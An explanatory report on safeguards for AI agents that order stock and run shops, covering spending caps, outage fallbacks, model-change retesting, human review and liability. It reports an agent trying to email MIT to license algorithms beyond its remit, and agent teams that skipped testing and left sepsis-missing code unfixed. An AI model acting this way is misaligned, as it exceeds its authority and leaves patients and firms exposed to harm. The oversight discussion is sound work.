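An agent with excessive permissions can act on its mistakes before anyone catches them. Andon Labs' human reviewers stopped an agent from emailing MIT to license its algorithms on behalf of a vending machine business. The agent would have sent the message if it had had direct access to email.

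Limits also need to cover every way an agent can lose money. An agent that may spend $80 per order but can place any number of orders could spend $1,600 in a day by placing 20. A firm therefore needs a limit on total spending and separate limits on discounts, refunds and credits. Simulations by Long and colleagues showed that a cap on total spending can lower both average costs and how much costs vary between runs.

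In *MANGO Arena*, the program recorded failed calls as orders of zero, so an outage looked the same as a decision to order nothing. Suppose this happens for three days in a shop that sells 4 units a day, waits four days for deliveries and normally orders back up to 20. Starting four days after the outage begins, three daily deliveries are missing. The 4 units of safety stock cover the first day, and the shop falls 8 units short over the next two. Its first order after the outage is for 16 units instead of the usual 4, so the supplier sees a jump in orders even though customer demand hasn't changed.

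The program should distinguish a missing answer from an order of zero, and use a simple formula to set orders until the model responds again. In this example, the program would have ordered 4 units a day with the formula, and the shop would have lost no sales.

When a provider replaces or retires a model, the new version can place different orders even though the firm is using the same instructions, which it tuned for the old version. Nobody at the firm is looking for a problem because they haven't changed anything. In the Beer Game, the same rewording of the goal lowered costs for some models and raised them for others. A firm can ask for a fixed version where the provider offers one, and repeat its own tests before moving to the next. Retesting may delay a useful upgrade, and the firm will still have to switch when the provider withdraws the old version.

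**Staff who stop checking.** A buyer who has approved 200 sensible orders in a row will probably read the next one less carefully, even though it may be the order for 3,000 gloves. Mona's baristas noticed its strange purchases only after the goods had arrived, and put them on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". A firm can test whether reviewers still read what they approve by occasionally adding a deliberately wrong order to the queue.

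Human review can work when people have time for it and the decision is clearly serious, but no manager can give the same attention to every order for milk. In August 2026 Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation before carrying it out.

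### When each agent does only its own part

A firm might try to save on human checks by having agents check one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tests this by comparing single agents with teams of nine running the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and missing a case is fatal.

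The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the test shows which goal the agents give up. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Meeting the 95% target means treating at least 27 of them, and even if nobody else is treated, that costs an average of $1,445 per patient.

In each team, one agent acted as manager and divided the work among eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the study, the share of sepsis cases that the team's program caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and no more than about 5 for the two weakest models. On a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A firm therefore can't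 use tests of a single agent, or the team's results on another task, to predict how a team will behave.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program and to discover that it missed patients. When they discovered this, they were less likely to fix it, because the fault was often outside their own part. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task. The link was much weaker in the recommender task.

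Group chats and peer reviews did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file. This brought the sepsis teams back to about the level of a single agent. In the recommender task, it closed most of the gap for every model except Opus 4.6, for which about half the gap remained. The lead made the team test and fix its program, while the document seems to have made each programmer more cautious.

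All the agents in this study were versions of Claude, and none of them ordered stock, but the same thing could easily happen in a shop. A pricing agent might cut the price of lemonade for the weekend while an ordering agent buys according to last week's sales. Both would complete their tasks correctly, but the lemonade would run out on Saturday morning. To prevent this, a lead responsible for availability would have to compare the promotion with the order and be able to change either.

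Authority alone isn't enough, though. The chief executive agent in Project Vend had plenty and mostly used it to approve requests. The safety leads, by contrast, had a defined result that they could check by running the program.

### Safeguards and what they cost

Few of these safeguards have evidence from a controlled test, and none of that evidence comes from a real business.

| Safeguard | Main cost | Evidence |
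|---|---|---|
| Stock records the agent can't edit | Staff time to count goods | Advised; Project Vend improved its records along with much else |
| Trial in which the agent only recommends | Paying for the agent and the buyer at once | Advised; Petersson recommends a version of it |
| Approval above a set value | Delays and staff time | Used in Project Vend, where it stopped some mistakes; no controlled test |
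| Cap on total spending | May block an order the firm needs | Tested in simulation |
| Fallback formula | Keeping its estimates up to date | Advised; the formulas themselves are well tested |
| Retest after every model change | Model fees, staff time and later upgrades | Advised |
| One named person responsible | Part of that person's working week | Tested only with an agent in the role |

The time a buyer spends on approvals depends mostly on the order value above which the firm requires them. Suppose an agent proposes 300 orders a week and a buyer needs six minutes to check one properly. If 30 of the orders are above the limit, checking takes three hours a week. If the firm lowers the limit so that 150 orders need approval, checking takes 15 hours, and the buyer will probably start to skim. A higher limit with careful checks may protect the firm better, as long as the firm also caps the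 total the agent can spend on smaller orders.

A trial in which the agent only recommends is the natural first stage. Petersson advises large companies to let an AI run a "shadow copy" of the business alongside the real one and see where it fails. But this kind of trial misses two kinds of failure. If the buyer's orders still go to the supplier, the agent starts each day from stock levels that the buyer has kept sensible, so its mistakes never build up. Customers also have no reason to argue with an agent that can't give them anything, so the trial doesn't show how it would respond if they did.

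A small live trial should therefore come next, using cheap, durable products so that mistakes can accumulate without doing much harm. The person responsible should have the authority to switch the agent off and should decide in advance what result would justify it. The fallback formula has to be ready before the trial starts, because something else must be able to place the next day's orders if the agent is switched off.

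### Who pays for a bad order

In most cases the firm that deployed the agent has to pay for an order the agent placed by mistake. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that every US state except New York has adopted, allows software to form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what it did. A wholesaler that receives an order for 3,000 gloves can normally deliver them and demand payment. The firm may be able to send the gloves back if the wholesaler accepts returns, or contest the order if the wholesaler knew it was a mistake.

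Promises to customers can be binding too. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave them wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for what the chatbot told people. A customer who must have known that an offer was a mistake has a weaker claim, so a court would be unlikely to make a shop deliver a Cybertruck for $1. But the shop would probably have to honour an unauthorised discount of 20%, because it looks like a normal offer.

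The firm can seldom recover the loss from the model's provider. Standard business terms typically exclude lost profits and limit the provider's liability to roughly the fees the customer paid over the past year. Running 20 simulated vending machines for six months with GPT-6.1 Sol cost about $240 in fees, so compensation on that scale would cover very little spoiled stock. A company that sells a complete ordering system might accept more of the risk, but the buyer has to negotiate this before signing.

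Contracts can also protect people who had no say in the agent's decisions. Lichtenberg reports that Andon Labs itself employs Luna's staff and guarantees their pay, so they don't lose wages when the shop loses money.

AI legislation now proposed in the US Congress would change little for a firm whose agent buys too much stock. Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026) compares three major proposals, none of which is law. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. A supplier or customer harmed by an agent might then have a claim against the model's developer. The firm that deployed the agent is probably not a third party to its own order, though the final wording could change that. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model,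 which could delay upgrades but would not determine who pays for unwanted stock.
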